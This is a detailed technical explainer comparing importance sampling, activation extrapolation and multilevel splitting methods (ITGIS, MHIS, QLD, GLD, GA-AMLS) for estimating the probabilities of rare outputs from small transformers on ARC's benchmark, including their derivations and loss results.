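
ITGIS loses nothing by treating positions separately if each token adds a fixed amount to the target's logit, regardless of the rest of the input. In transformers, though, a token's effect often depends on the other tokens. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model whose target logit is high only when the last two tokens of the input are the same.

Suppose each of those two positions holds one of 1,000 equally likely tokens. Having "cat" in the last position helps only if "cat" is also in the position before it. Averaged over inputs, "cat" helps as much as any other token, so all the scores are equal and $q$ stays the same as $p$. Chance differences between batches might eventually shift $q$ toward one token in both positions. Matches would then be common, but nearly all would be the same pair, and the estimate would usually miss the other 999.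 No proposal with independent positions can make all 1,000 matching pairs likely at once.

MHIS removes the restriction by scoring whole inputs. Its proposal distribution is

$$q(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\exp\left(\frac{M_t(x)}{T}\right),$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If a match raises the target's logit by $7T$, each matching pair becomes about 1,100 times as likely relative to a pair that doesn't match. About half of all inputs drawn from $q$ then end in a match, spread evenly over the 1,000 pairs. When every token does contribute a fixed amount, the exponential of the sum splits into a product over positions, and this $q$ is the same as ITGIS's. Any advantage of the MHIS proposal therefore comes from interactions between tokens. Wu thinks larger models have more of these, which would explain why MHIS overtakes ITGIS as the models grow.

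### MHIS: walking through whole inputs

The difficulty with this $q$ is drawing samples from it. Calculating $Z$ directly would mean running the model on every possible input. MHIS uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a random walk that only ever compares two inputs, so $Z$ cancels. In the long run, the walk visits each input in proportion to $q$. It starts from an input drawn from $p$, and each step goes as follows:

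1. Pick a random position $i$ in the current input $x$.
2. Calculate the gradient $g$ of the target's logit with respect to the token in that position.
3. Draw a replacement token $v$ with probability proportional to $p_i(v)\exp(g_v/T)$, which gives a candidate input $x'$.
4. Run the model on $x'$ and calculate the acceptance ratio $r$. Move to $x'$ with probability $r$, or with certainty if $r$ is above 1. Otherwise stay at $x$ and count it again.

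The replacement step adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that uses gradients to optimize text token by token. Without gradients, the walk would have to draw replacements at random from $p_i$, and most of them would not make the target more likely.

With $\phi(x'|x)$ for the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$, the acceptance ratio is

$$r=\frac{q(x')\,\phi(x|x')}{q(x)\,\phi(x'|x)}=\frac{p_i(x'_i)}{p_i(x_i)}\cdot\exp\left(\frac{M_t(x')-M_t(x)}{T}\right)\cdot\frac{\phi(x|x')}{\phi(x'|x)}.$$

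The first two factors compare how likely the two inputs are under $q$. The last factor corrects for the gradient making some moves easier to propose than to reverse. Suppose two tokens are equally common under $p_i$, and the gradient predicts that swapping one for the other will raise the target's logit by $3T$. If the logit does rise by $3T$, and the slopes are the same at both inputs, $r$ is 1 and the walk always accepts the swap. If the logit rises by only $T$, $r$ is $e^{1-3}$, or about 0.14, and the walk usually rejects the swap. A poor gradient therefore slows the walk but doesn't change the distribution it converges to.

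The early part of the walk depends on the starting input, so MHIS discards the first steps, called the burn-in, before recording samples. Even after that, consecutive samples differ by at most one token, so they carry less information than the same number of independent draws. The walk may also fail to reach some of the inputs that matter. For example, to get from four copies of one token to four copies of another, it has to pass through mixtures, and if these have low target logits, it may almost never get there.

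The recorded samples still need weights. From the definition of $q$, the weight of an input is $p(x)/q(x)=Z\exp(-M_t(x)/T)$, so $Z$ is needed after all. Wu and Hilton estimate it from the same samples, using the fact that the average of $\exp(-M_t(x)/T)$ over inputs from $q$ is exactly $1/Z$. Substituting this gives the final estimate as a ratio:

$$\hat p=\frac{\sum_{j:\,M(x_j)=t}\exp(-M_t(x_j)/T)}{\sum_{j}\exp(-M_t(x_j)/T)}.$$

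Anyone implementing the method from Wu's pseudocode should note that its last line has the weight upside down.

Owen calls this type of ratio a self-normalized importance sampling estimate. It is slightly biased for a finite number of samples, and even the best possible $q$ leaves some error, because estimating the denominator requires samples that look ordinary under $p$, while estimating the numerator requires hits. With the best $q$, about half of the samples are hits. The lowest possible relative error with 65,536 independent samples is then about 0.8%, which is negligible here. Wu and Hilton report that how they estimate $Z$ hardly matters in practice, since most of the error comes from other steps.

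### Turning a search into an estimate

MHIS finds inputs that produce the target and weights each one. Wu and Hilton observe that any method of searching for failures can become an estimator in the same way, if we can calculate the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$, where $q(x)$ is the probability that the search returns $x$. Angell and colleagues do this for full responses, using a model steered toward harmful text as the proposal.

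Many searches don't meet this condition. A program that improves a prompt over hundreds of random edits could reach the same prompt by a huge number of routes, and $q(x)$ is the sum of the probabilities of all those routes. MHIS avoids that sum because the theory of Metropolis–Hastings gives the walk's long-run distribution. A search that always returns the same input has a $q$ that is easy to calculate but useless, since it covers no other inputs. The weighted estimate is then the probability of that input, which is $10^{-66}$ for 33 tokens with a probability of 0.01 each. The target output could be far more likely than that if many other inputs also produce it.

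The ratio also requires the exact value of $p(x)$. This is easy to calculate in the benchmark, but nobody has a formula for the probability of a real user's prompt. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second language model to define $D$. $p(x)$ would then be a product of that model's next-token probabilities, but changing one token would alter the probabilities of all the tokens after it, so each step of MHIS would need more computation. ITGIS would need a new definition, because it relies on independent positions.

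Even with exact weights, both methods return zero if the search finds no hits, which Parulekar and Liu found to be common for the rarest targets. For example, in the last row of the temperature table ($T=5$), the estimate would be zero in about 98% of experiments and about 41 times too high in nearly all the others.

The search may find no hits for several reasons. Gradients describe the effect of small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one. For a function like the SHA-256 hash, gradients give no useful guidance. Both methods also aim only to raise the target's logit, so they may favor inputs that raise a competing token's logit just as much. An input adds nothing to the sum over hits if another token's logit is even slightly higher than the target's.

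## How can a rare output's probability be extrapolated from activations?

Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's activations or logits on ordinary inputs, then estimates a rare output's probability from the distribution's tail. In their slides, Wu and Hilton call such methods "non-constructive" because they don't require finding an input that produces the output. Xu had looked for such estimates in his earlier post for the Alignment Research Center.

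Extrapolation avoids two problems with importance sampling. The fitted distribution can extend beyond the sampled activations, so the estimate can be above zero even when no sample produces the rare output. The method also needs only samples from $D$, not a formula for the probability of each input. ARC notes that both of its extrapolation methods could be applied unchanged to text from a separate generative model. However, the estimate depends on how well the fitted distribution matches the true one in a region that may contain no samples.

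### Fitting a bell curve to the logit gap

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is the simplest version, and Wu and Hilton include it as a baseline. For each sampled input, it records the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit:

$$\Delta_t(x) = M_t(x) - \max_i M_i(x).$$

The gap is zero when the target has the highest logit and negative otherwise. GLD estimates the gap's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, treats the gap as Gaussian (a bell curve), and calculates the probability that it reaches zero. If the mean is −18 and the standard deviation is 3, zero is six standard deviations above the mean, a level that a Gaussian variable reaches about once in a billion draws.

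With 65,536 samples, the uncertainty in $\mu$ and $\sigma$ changes this estimate by only about 10%. The assumed shape of the distribution matters far more. A Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom looks much like a bell curve but has heavier tails. With the same mean and standard deviation, it gives a probability of about 1 in 3,500, 290,000 times higher.

In that case the mistake would be visible in the sample, which would contain about 19 hits. But the sample might not reveal a difference further out in the tail. Suppose one input in a million puts the model into an unusual state in which it outputs the target one time in ten. The true probability is then at least 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the Gaussian estimate, but a set of 65,536 samples would have a 94% chance of containing no such input.

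In practice, Wu and Hilton replace the Gaussian tail with a more flexible formula:

$$\exp\left(-\left(\frac{a\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}\right)^2+b\right)+c.$$

The exponential follows the height of the bell curve instead of the area under its tail. Over the benchmark's range, the height is about 4.5 to 6.2 times the area, so the constant $b$ can correct for most of the difference. Setting $a = 1/\sqrt{2}$ reproduces the Gaussian exponent, and a smaller $a$ makes the tail heavier. The constant $c$ sets a floor, and $\epsilon$ limits the effect of very small standard deviations.

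Wu and Hilton choose all four constants for each input distribution by minimizing the loss across its targets, so GLD relies on known probabilities, as the fitted correction does. It still did barely better than the best constant estimate. The Gaussian shape probably isn't the only problem, since the fit can adjust how heavy the tail is. The mean and standard deviation of the gap also seem to be poor predictors of which targets are rarer.

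### Recombining parts of activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) came out of these failed Gaussian fits. Hilton recalls that the team first modeled the logits as Gaussian and found that the body of the distribution predicted its tails poorly. The Gaussian model was still useful because it let them split the logits into two independent pieces. QLD keeps this split but uses the observed values of each piece instead of a Gaussian distribution.

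Suppose the target appears only when two parts of an activation are both unusually large. In 1,000 runs, the first part is large enough twice and the second part three times, but never both in the same run, so counting outputs gives an estimate of zero. If the parts are independent, though, the estimated chance that both are large is $\frac{2}{1000} \times \frac{3}{1000}$, or 6 in a million. Pairing every first part with every second part gives the same answer, because 6 of the million pairs have both parts large enough.

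For a language model, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on $n$ inputs from $D$, and record the final activation $v$ of each, from which the model calculates the logits.
2. Whiten the activations, which means shifting, rescaling and mixing their coordinates until each has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two are correlated. Call the result $u$.
3. Choose a direction $d$, a vector of length 1 in the whitened space.
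4. Split each $u$ into $a + b$, where $a$ is the part that lies along $d$ and $b$ is everything perpendicular to it.
5. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, for a total of $n^2$ synthetic activations.
6. Report the fraction of synthetic activations that give the target the highest logit.

In symbols, with $S$ for the set of whitened activations that produce the target, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\Big|\big\{(i,j) : a^{(i)} + b^{(j)} \in S\big\}\Big|.$$

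In two dimensions, if $x$ and $y$ both have mean 0 and variance 1 but a correlation of 0.8, whitening can keep $x$ and replace $y$ with $(y - 0.8x)/0.6$. The new variable also has variance 1 but is uncorrelated with $x$. For the benchmark's 512-dimensional activations, the formula is $u = A^{-1}(v - \mu)$, where $\mu$ is now the average activation and $A$ is a matrix that satisfies $AA^\top = \Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the samples. Any two perpendicular directions in the whitened space are uncorrelated, so the two parts in step 4 are uncorrelated for any choice of $d$.

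### Counting four billion pairs without visiting them

With $n = 65{,}536$, there are about 4.3 billion synthetic activations, but QLD doesn't have to check them one at a time because $S$ is convex. Each logit is a linear function of the final activation (apart from a constant), so the target's logit exceeds a given competitor's on one side of a flat boundary. $S$ is the region where all 48,261 such conditions hold. This makes it convex, which means that a straight line can enter and leave it only once.

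Now fix one $b$ and vary the amount of $d$ added to it. Suppose the target starts 6 behind one competitor and gains 2 on it for each unit of $d$, so it catches up at 3 units. It starts 4 behind a second and gains 1 per unit, so it catches up at 4 units. It starts 10 ahead of a third but loses 1 per unit, so it stays ahead until 10 units. If no other competitors matter, the target wins when the amount is between 4 and 10.

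QLD calculates this interval for every $b$ and sorts the $a$ values once by their signed length along $d$. Counting the values inside an interval then takes two binary searches of about 16 steps each, instead of 65,536 separate checks. Most of the remaining work per target is finding the intervals, since each involves the whole vocabulary.

Wu points out that splitting the activations into $k$ parts would give $n^k$ synthetic activations, or about 280 trillion for three parts at the benchmark's budget. But the sorting shortcut depends on there being two parts, one of them one-dimensional, so other splits would take more computation. Each extra part would also require another independence assumption.

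### How many samples the split saves

Recombination helps most when both parts contribute about equally to the target behavior. If $a$ alone determines whether the target behavior occurs, pairing it with a different $b$ has no effect, so QLD gives the same answer as naive sampling.

A simplified case gives the size of the gain. Suppose the target wins when the contributions of $a$ and $b$ add up to more than a threshold $s$, and that the contributions are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$. Ignoring slowly changing factors, the probability of the target is

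$$p \approx \exp\left(-\frac{s^2}{2(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2)}\right).$$

The largest of $n$ draws from a Gaussian is typically about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean. In naive sampling, one run has to supply both contributions. In QLD, the largest contribution from $a$ can meet the largest from $b$ even if they came from different runs, so the first hit appears when $(\sigma_a+\sigma_b)\sqrt{2\ln n} \approx s$. Solving for $n$ gives

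$$n \approx p^{-k}, \qquad k = \frac{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}{(\sigma_a+\sigma_b)^2}.$$

This agrees with the three cases Wu and Hilton discuss: an even split, a one-to-two split, and no split. The table adds a one-to-ten split from the same formula.

| Ratio of $\sigma_a$ to $\sigma_b$ | Samples needed | For $p = 10^{-9}$ | Rarest target within reach of 65,536 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | $p^{-1/2}$ | 32,000 | 1 in 4.3 billion |
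| 1 to 2 | $p^{-5/9}$ | 100,000 | 1 in 470 million |
| 1 to 10 | $p^{-0.83}$ | 33 million | 1 in 590,000 |
| No split | $p^{-1}$ | 1 billion | 1 in 65,536 |

A moderately uneven split only slightly reduces QLD's advantage over naive sampling. At $p = 10^{-9}$, QLD needs about three times as many samples with a one-to-two split as with an even one, but still 10,000 times fewer than naive sampling.

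Hits start to appear at these sample sizes, but a precise estimate takes more samples. Suppose a target with probability $p = 10^{-9}$ requires both parts to be in separate tails, each with probability $\sqrt{p}$, or about 1 in 32,000. On average, 65,536 samples would contain only about two suitable values of each part. QLD would return zero in 24% of experiments, and its relative error would be about 110%. Naive sampling with the same budget would have a relative error of over 12,000%. The 4.3 billion pairs therefore give a much less precise estimate than 4.3 billion independent runs would, because they reuse the same few extreme values.

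Wu also tried fitting a Gaussian to one of the two parts and keeping the observed values of the other. This gives a positive estimate even when every synthetic activation is far from $S$, but it performed worse than standard QLD.

### Choosing the direction

Wu and Hilton set $d$ to the direction of the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output the target. The whitened space is centered on the average activation and measures distance in standard deviations, so this vector is the smallest change from the average that produces the target. If whitened activations were Gaussian, their density at $u$ would be proportional to $\exp(-\|u\|^2/2)$, where $\|u\|$ is the length of $u$. A vector of length 6 would then be about 665 times as likely as one of length 7. Among vectors that produce the target, the shortest would therefore be the most likely.

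To find the point of $S$ closest to the origin, the public code uses a randomized procedure that projects a point onto the conditions it violates. Parulekar and Liu fixed a bug that made this procedure treat barely satisfied conditions as violated.

The choice of direction came from experiments with several candidates, and the argument for an even split doesn't fully support it. If the target had only one competing token, the boundary of $S$ would be flat, and $d$, the direction of the shortest vector reaching it, would be perpendicular to it. Moving perpendicular to $d$ would then leave the gap between the two logits unchanged, so $b$ would contribute nothing and QLD would reduce to naive sampling. QLD can gain from this direction only because the target has thousands of competitors. Different values of $b$ raise or lower different competing logits, which changes how large the component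 along $d$ must be for the target to have the highest logit.

Another candidate direction was the target token's column of the matrix that produces the logits, converted to the whitened space. No other direction raises the target's logit faster, but the logits of competing tokens may rise just as quickly along it.

### Why uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other

Whitening removes correlation, which measures only linear relationships. QLD needs the stronger condition of independence, under which knowing one part gives no information about the other. Zero correlation implies independence for jointly Gaussian variables, but not in general.

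Suppose $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a coin toss decides whether $b$ equals $a$ or $-a$. The two are uncorrelated, because $b$ averages zero whatever the value of $a$, but they are strongly dependent, because they always have the same absolute value. Their sum exceeds 6 only if $a$ exceeds 3 and the coin gives $b = a$, which has a probability of about 1 in 1,500. Recombining values of $a$ and $b$ from different draws gives an estimate of about 1 in 90,000, which is about 60 times too low.

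Dependence can also make the estimate too high. A random point on a circle with radius 1 has uncorrelated horizontal and vertical coordinates, and each is above 0.9 about 14% of the time. They can't both be above 0.9, because the point would then lie outside the circle. Recombination would still give this impossible event a probability of about 2%.

Transformers impose a constraint similar to the circle's. Just before the model calculates the logits, LayerNorm rescales each activation to a standard length, apart from some fixed adjustments. An activation that is unusually large in one direction must therefore be smaller overall in the others, but QLD doesn't apply this constraint to its synthetic activations. With 512 coordinates, the constraint alone probably causes little dependence. Parulekar and Liu place more emphasis on heavy tails and on a few coordinates with extreme values, whose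 effects can remain after whitening.

Recombination may also produce some activations that no real input could, which would help explain why QLD's overestimates grow as the targets get rarer. If these activations added $10^{-7}$ to every estimate, the estimate would be only 1% too high for a target with probability $10^{-5}$, but about 100 times too high for one with probability $10^{-9}$.

### What a larger budget can fix

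QLD has two sources of error. An uneven split makes hits scarce and the estimate noisy, but this error disappears with enough samples. Dependence between $a$ and $b$ biases the estimate, and more samples don't remove this bias, because QLD converges to the probability that the target would have if $a$ and $b$ were independent. In the coin-toss example, a billion draws would still give about 1 in 90,000.

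Wu and Hilton tested this by giving QLD more samples than the benchmark allows. Its loss fell at first, then leveled off above that of the importance sampling methods. This would be expected if dependence caused most of the remaining error. They measured the loss after the fitted correction, so a bias shared by all the targets can't explain the plateau. The exact height of the plateau is less certain, because these tests came before the fix to the search for $d$.

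Parulekar and Liu's results appear to support the same conclusion. They ran QLD five times on each of 264 targets, and the typical standard deviation between runs was at most 0.04 in $\log_{10}$ units, or about 10%. Average errors varied much more across targets, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.8 in $\log_{10}$ units, or factors of 4 to 63. However, the runs seem to have used the same stored activations for each model and input distribution. If so, they could show randomness in the search for $d$ but not error from too few samples, and Wu and Hilton's results with larger budgets are better evidence.

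QLD also makes little use of the model's internals. Hilton acknowledges that working with the final activations is essentially equivalent to working with the logits, and that the methods ARC hopes to develop would also use the earlier layers. Wu calls QLD a hybrid because it gets its distribution from sampled runs and then calculates the probability from that distribution. He also tried carrying means and covariances through the network layer by layer, but these estimates were poor because the activations were "highly non-Gaussian", especially when the inputs had only a few possible values.

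## Which method came closest to the true probabilities?

The two importance sampling methods came closest. Averaged over the eight input distributions, ITGIS had the lowest loss on the one-layer model and MHIS on the other two, though the two were nearly level at two layers. QLD came third at every size, and GLD barely beat the single constant that stands in for naive sampling. These are Wu and Hilton's average Itakura–Saito losses after the fitted correction (lower is better):

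| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The QLD row predates the bug fix by Parulekar and Liu, so it understates how well that method works.

### What the losses mean for a single estimate

At four layers, MHIS has an average loss of 1.48, the same as a single estimate that is 11 times too high or 3.8 times too low. The constant's average loss of 2.62 matches a single estimate that is 36 times too high or 5.3 times too low. These comparisons are only a rough guide, because a real set of estimates mixes errors of many sizes in both directions.

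The fitted correction allows a more direct reading. It can scale all of a method's estimates up or down together, and the loss is lowest when the ratio of the true probability $p$ to the corrected estimate $q$ averages exactly 1. Two of the three terms in the loss then cancel:

$$\text{average loss} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p}{q}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p}{q}\right] - 1 = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{q}{p}\right].$$

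Apart from a small effect of the leave-one-out procedure, the average loss is therefore the average amount by which the natural log of the estimate exceeds that of the true probability. At four layers, the typical corrected estimate is 4.4 times the true probability for MHIS ($e^{1.48}$), 8.7 times for QLD and 14 times for the constant. The corrected estimates tend to be too high because the loss penalizes underestimates more, so the less informative a method's output is about a target, the more it helps to adjust the estimate upward.

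If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the variance of $\ln(q/p)$ is twice the loss. Suppose MHIS gives a corrected estimate of 1 in a million for a token on the four-layer model. The true probability is most likely near 1 in 4.4 million, and there is about a two-thirds chance that it lies between 1 in 25 million and 1 in 800,000. An estimate this accurate can distinguish a probability of $10^{-5}$ from one of $10^{-9}$, but often not $10^{-7}$ from $10^{-8}$.

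### Why the order changes with model size

ITGIS and QLD beat the constant by smaller margins as the number of layers increases. ITGIS's margin falls from 1.12 on the one-layer model to 0.89 on the two-layer model and 0.70 on the four-layer model, while QLD's falls from 0.79 to 0.50 to 0.46. MHIS's margin is 0.94 on both smaller models and rises to 1.14 on the four-layer model, about two and a half times QLD's.

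ARC believes that ITGIS falls behind on larger models because they are harder to approximate as linear functions and more of their behavior depends on interactions between tokens. This fits how the methods work, since only MHIS scores whole inputs. But ARC inferred this explanation from the losses, and the test also differs slightly between models. Wu and Hilton chose the targets separately for each model, and the constant baseline's loss rises with model size, which implies that the true probabilities are somewhat more spread out on larger models.

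The crossover looks solid, at least for these three models. It appeared again when Parulekar and Liu reran both methods and scored the raw estimates, without the correction, using their own loss. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the average loss of ITGIS was about half that of MHIS at one layer (225 against 456). The two were almost equal at two layers (443 and 453), and MHIS was well ahead at four (380 against 707).

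It is less clear why QLD does worse as layers are added. One guess is that extra layers create more dependence between the two parts of the activation that QLD treats as independent. Most of the decline occurs between the one-layer and two-layer models, with little change from two layers to four, so these three models are a poor basis for predicting how QLD would do on a model with a hundred layers.

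### Large differences between input distributions

Results varied a lot around these averages. The best result named here is MHIS on the in-context-learning prompts at four layers, with a loss of 0.55, meaning its estimates were typically 1.7 times too high. No method did well on hexadecimal strings at four layers. On Spanish words, QLD beat both search methods on the one-layer model, although ITGIS had a strong advantage when averaged over the three model sizes.

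Asked about this spread during his talk, Hilton said only that some distributions may be much harder than others. Interactions between tokens could plausibly explain the in-context-learning result. For example, a model that copies words from the prompt might output the target "rabbit" when "rabbit" fills the gap after "R for" and the prompt also ends in "R for". Neither condition would help much without the other, so average slopes would give ITGIS a weak signal, while MHIS could continue its walk from a prompt that met both conditions once it had found one.

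The raw estimates fit this account. On these prompts, Parulekar and Liu found that ITGIS did better than MHIS at one and two layers. At four layers, ITGIS's loss jumped to 940, while MHIS's was 39. The jump may have occurred because only the deepest model relied heavily on such combinations, but a badly chosen temperature for ITGIS could also have caused it.

The other two cases are harder to explain. For the Spanish words, perhaps so many different inputs lead to each target that a search finds only some of them, which wouldn't affect QLD. For the hexadecimal strings, different methods may have failed for different reasons. In the rerun, ITGIS had its worst score on this distribution at every model size. GA-AMLS, which works with activations, also underestimated most severely there, and Parulekar and Liu attribute this mainly to a mismatch between the assumed and actual tails of the activations.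 QLD makes different assumptions about the activations, so this explanation may not apply to it.

Each average covers only eight distributions, so one unusual result can noticeably shift it. Without the in-context-learning prompts, the MHIS average at four layers would be 1.61 instead of 1.48. The apparent improvement of MHIS between two and four layers may therefore be due in large part to that one distribution. The gap of 0.05 between ITGIS and MHIS at two layers is too small to be meaningful.

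### How much depends on the scoring

Wu and Hilton also plotted some of the estimates before correction. Each point is a target token, with its true probability on the horizontal axis and its estimate on the vertical axis, so a perfect method would put every point on the diagonal. Many ITGIS and MHIS points instead lie along the bottom edge, which marks estimates of zero. In similar plots by Parulekar and Liu, QLD has no estimates of zero, but most of its points lie above the diagonal.

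The effect of these zeros on the corrected score depends on which targets get them. Suppose the targets' probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and a method gives the exact answer for the more common half and zero for the rarer half. The correction would raise the zeros to about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, and the average loss would be about 0.4, far lower than any in the table. If the same number of zeros fell on random targets, no single floor would fit them all, and the loss would be about 2.1, close to QLD's at two and four layers.

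The search methods, ITGIS and MHIS, must have returned zeros or severe underestimates for some of the more common targets as well as for the rarer half. Their uncorrected average losses in the rerun were between 225 and 707, but under the same assumption about the targets, zeros on the rarer half alone would add only about 64. The correction can fix some of these underestimates and remove much of QLD's upward bias.

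As a check, Wu and Hilton also scored the methods by squared error in log space, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. The average order of the methods changed little, so the search methods' lead over QLD doesn't come from the Itakura–Saito loss penalizing underestimates more heavily.

This check doesn't measure the effect of the correction, though, because the log-space error is also infinite for an estimate of zero, so the search methods need the correction under either loss. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the correction and used the repaired version of QLD, QLD moved ahead of both search methods on average. The original order is best understood as a ranking of how informative the methods' outputs are after calibration against known probabilities. It doesn't show which method's raw estimate to trust for a single unknown target.

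### A win over naive sampling and a setback for extrapolation

Hilton concluded that his team's methods had a significant advantage over naive sampling, but that "black-box" methods (the two importance sampling methods) did better than "white-box" ones such as QLD. He acknowledged that the labels are somewhat arbitrary, since the black-box methods also use gradients. The result still disappointed ARC, which was more excited about activation extrapolation than about search.

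Some features of the benchmark favored search. Because the input tokens were independent, their exact probabilities were available, which search needs and QLD doesn't. Search also got a separate budget for each target. But a larger budget alone wouldn't have put QLD ahead under the original scoring, because its loss leveled off above that of the search methods.

In another respect, the comparison may have unfairly favored QLD. Hilton recalls putting a lot of effort into the search methods, but ARC describes them as relatively simple and says that more advanced ones might have done better. Its example is Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, which builds many texts in parallel, one token at a time, and repeatedly copies the partial texts that look most likely to end in the desired output. ARC didn't implement this method because it preferred extrapolation.

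The three models are closely related, so a quirk of their family could appear in all of them, and the results are not three independent tests.

The theoretical case for extrapolation concerns outputs whose triggering inputs are practically impossible to find, such as an input with a particular SHA-256 hash. The benchmark contains no such outputs, because Wu and Hilton needed every target to appear at least five times in 4.3 billion random runs to have usable ground truth. The comparison therefore couldn't test extrapolation's main advantage, which is that it works without finding examples, and it neither supports nor refutes the theoretical argument. When an audience member suggested that ARC didn't yet have the right algorithm for transformers, Hilton agreed that his team hadn't shown its approach could match sampling in realistic ones. By then the team had turned to much simpler networks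 with random weights, where there is less structure for an algorithm to find.

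## Does sampling rare activations directly work better?

On the benchmark, sampling rare activations directly usually gave raw estimates closer to the truth than QLD's. But some of its estimates were far too low, so QLD still scored better under losses that heavily penalize underestimates. Parulekar and Liu introduced the method, GA-AMLS, in July 2026. It adapts multilevel splitting, a general technique for rare events from the 1950s.

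### One tiny probability as a product of larger ones

Multilevel splitting needs a score $s(x)$ that measures how close a sample is to the rare event and reaches zero when the event happens. With a series of rising levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$, and $L_0 = -\infty$, the probability becomes a product:

$$\Pr[s(x) \ge 0] = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr\left[s(x) \ge L_k \mid s(x) \ge L_{k-1}\right].$$

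Each factor is the chance that a sample that has passed one level also passes the next. A probability of $10^{-9}$ could be split into nine stages, each with a factor of 0.1. With 2,000 independent samples per stage, or 18,000 in all, each factor would have a relative error of about 7% and the product about 20%. Naive sampling with 18,000 samples would have a relative error of about 24,000%.

Samples for the later stages are hard to get. The sixth stage, for example, needs samples typical of those that pass the fifth level, and only one ordinary sample in 100,000 passes it. The usual solution is to copy the samples that survive each stage and move the copies around at random, rejecting any move that takes a copy back below the level. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) lists two practical problems with the technique: choosing the levels and estimating each factor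 efficiently. Adaptive versions, which set each level from the scores of the current samples, appeared in the 2000s, according to *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015).

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied adaptive splitting to neural networks. One test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, with 500 properties that it should satisfy. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of them can be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about 3 seconds each. Naive sampling with 10 billion samples took about 3 minutes per property and found no violations for the eight properties where they were rarest. On image classifiers, the largest with about 2 million parameters, splitting agreed with naive sampling wherever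 the event was common enough for naive sampling to measure.

This technique suits images because a pixel can become very slightly brighter, so a copied image can move a short distance. Text can't be changed in such small steps. Wu and Hilton also pointed out that splitting over inputs still requires finding inputs that produce the rare behavior, which they had hoped to avoid. GA-AMLS avoids both problems by moving activations instead of inputs.

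### How GA-AMLS works

For one target token, the procedure in Parulekar and Liu's pseudocode is as follows:

1. Run the model on 65,536 inputs from $D$, record the final activations just before the last LayerNorm, and whiten them, as QLD does.
2. Choose a prior, which is an assumed distribution for the whitened activations. The default is an independent Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom in each of the 512 coordinates.
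3. Draw 2,000 of the recorded activations as the starting population.
4. Score each activation by its margin, the target's logit minus the highest competing logit.
5. Set the next threshold at the 60th percentile of the scores, or at zero if that percentile is above zero. Record the fraction of the population that reaches the threshold.
6. Discard the activations below the threshold, and copy the survivors at random until there are 2,000 again.
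7. Try to move each activation 900 times, rejecting any move that takes its score below the threshold.
8. Return to step 4 until the threshold is zero, then multiply the recorded fractions.

In the earlier bell-curve example, with a mean margin of −18 and a standard deviation of 3, the first three thresholds would be about −17.2, −15.0 and −13.4. The threshold would reach zero at the 23rd stage, after about 40 million attempted moves.

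Each move follows the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, one of the gradient-based schemes that Webb and colleagues had suggested as an improvement on their own random moves. From a whitened activation $u$, it proposes

$$u' = u + h\,\nabla \log \pi(u) + \sqrt{2h}\,\xi,$$

where $\pi$ is the prior, $h$ is the step size and $\xi$ is random noise. A Metropolis–Hastings test, as in MHIS, then accepts or rejects the proposal.

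The gradient in GA-AMLS is the slope of the prior's log density, which for the default prior is $-6u_j/(5+u_j^2)$ in coordinate $j$. It pulls each coordinate back toward ordinary values, and only the rising thresholds steer samples toward the target token. The pull is 1.33 at $u_j = 2$ but only 0.57 at $u_j = 10$, whereas under a Gaussian prior it would be 2 and 10. A heavy-tailed prior therefore lets a few coordinates stay extreme. Since the slope has a simple formula, GA-AMLS needs no backward passes through the model.

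Parulekar and Liu chose these settings using more common tokens, as Wu and Hilton had done for their temperatures. In matched comparisons, a Gaussian prior gave a median loss 5.12 times higher than the Student-t prior. Plain random-walk moves, even with twice as many steps, gave a median loss 2.10 times higher than the gradient-guided ones. The choice of prior seems to have mattered more than the type of move.

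### A different order on the same benchmark

Parulekar and Liu scored raw estimates with their Shifted-Power Bregman loss, which is roughly symmetric at $\alpha = 1.5$ and punishes underestimates much more at $\alpha = 2$. These are the average losses over the eight input distributions (lower is better):

| Method | $\alpha=1.5$, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | $\alpha=2$, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
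|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

With the symmetric setting, GA-AMLS clearly beat QLD at one and four layers and nearly tied with it at two. It had the lower loss in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. The near tie at two layers comes from the hexadecimal strings, where the loss was 273 for GA-AMLS and 66 for QLD. Without them, the average losses at two layers would be 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD. GA-AMLS also had lower squared error in log space than QLD at all three model sizes.

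ITGIS and MHIS performed best in 2024 but are now far behind because the fitted correction no longer raises their zero estimates. At $\alpha = 1.5$, a zero estimate for a token with probability $10^{-7}$ gives a loss of about 334, more than a hundred times the loss from a tenfold error.

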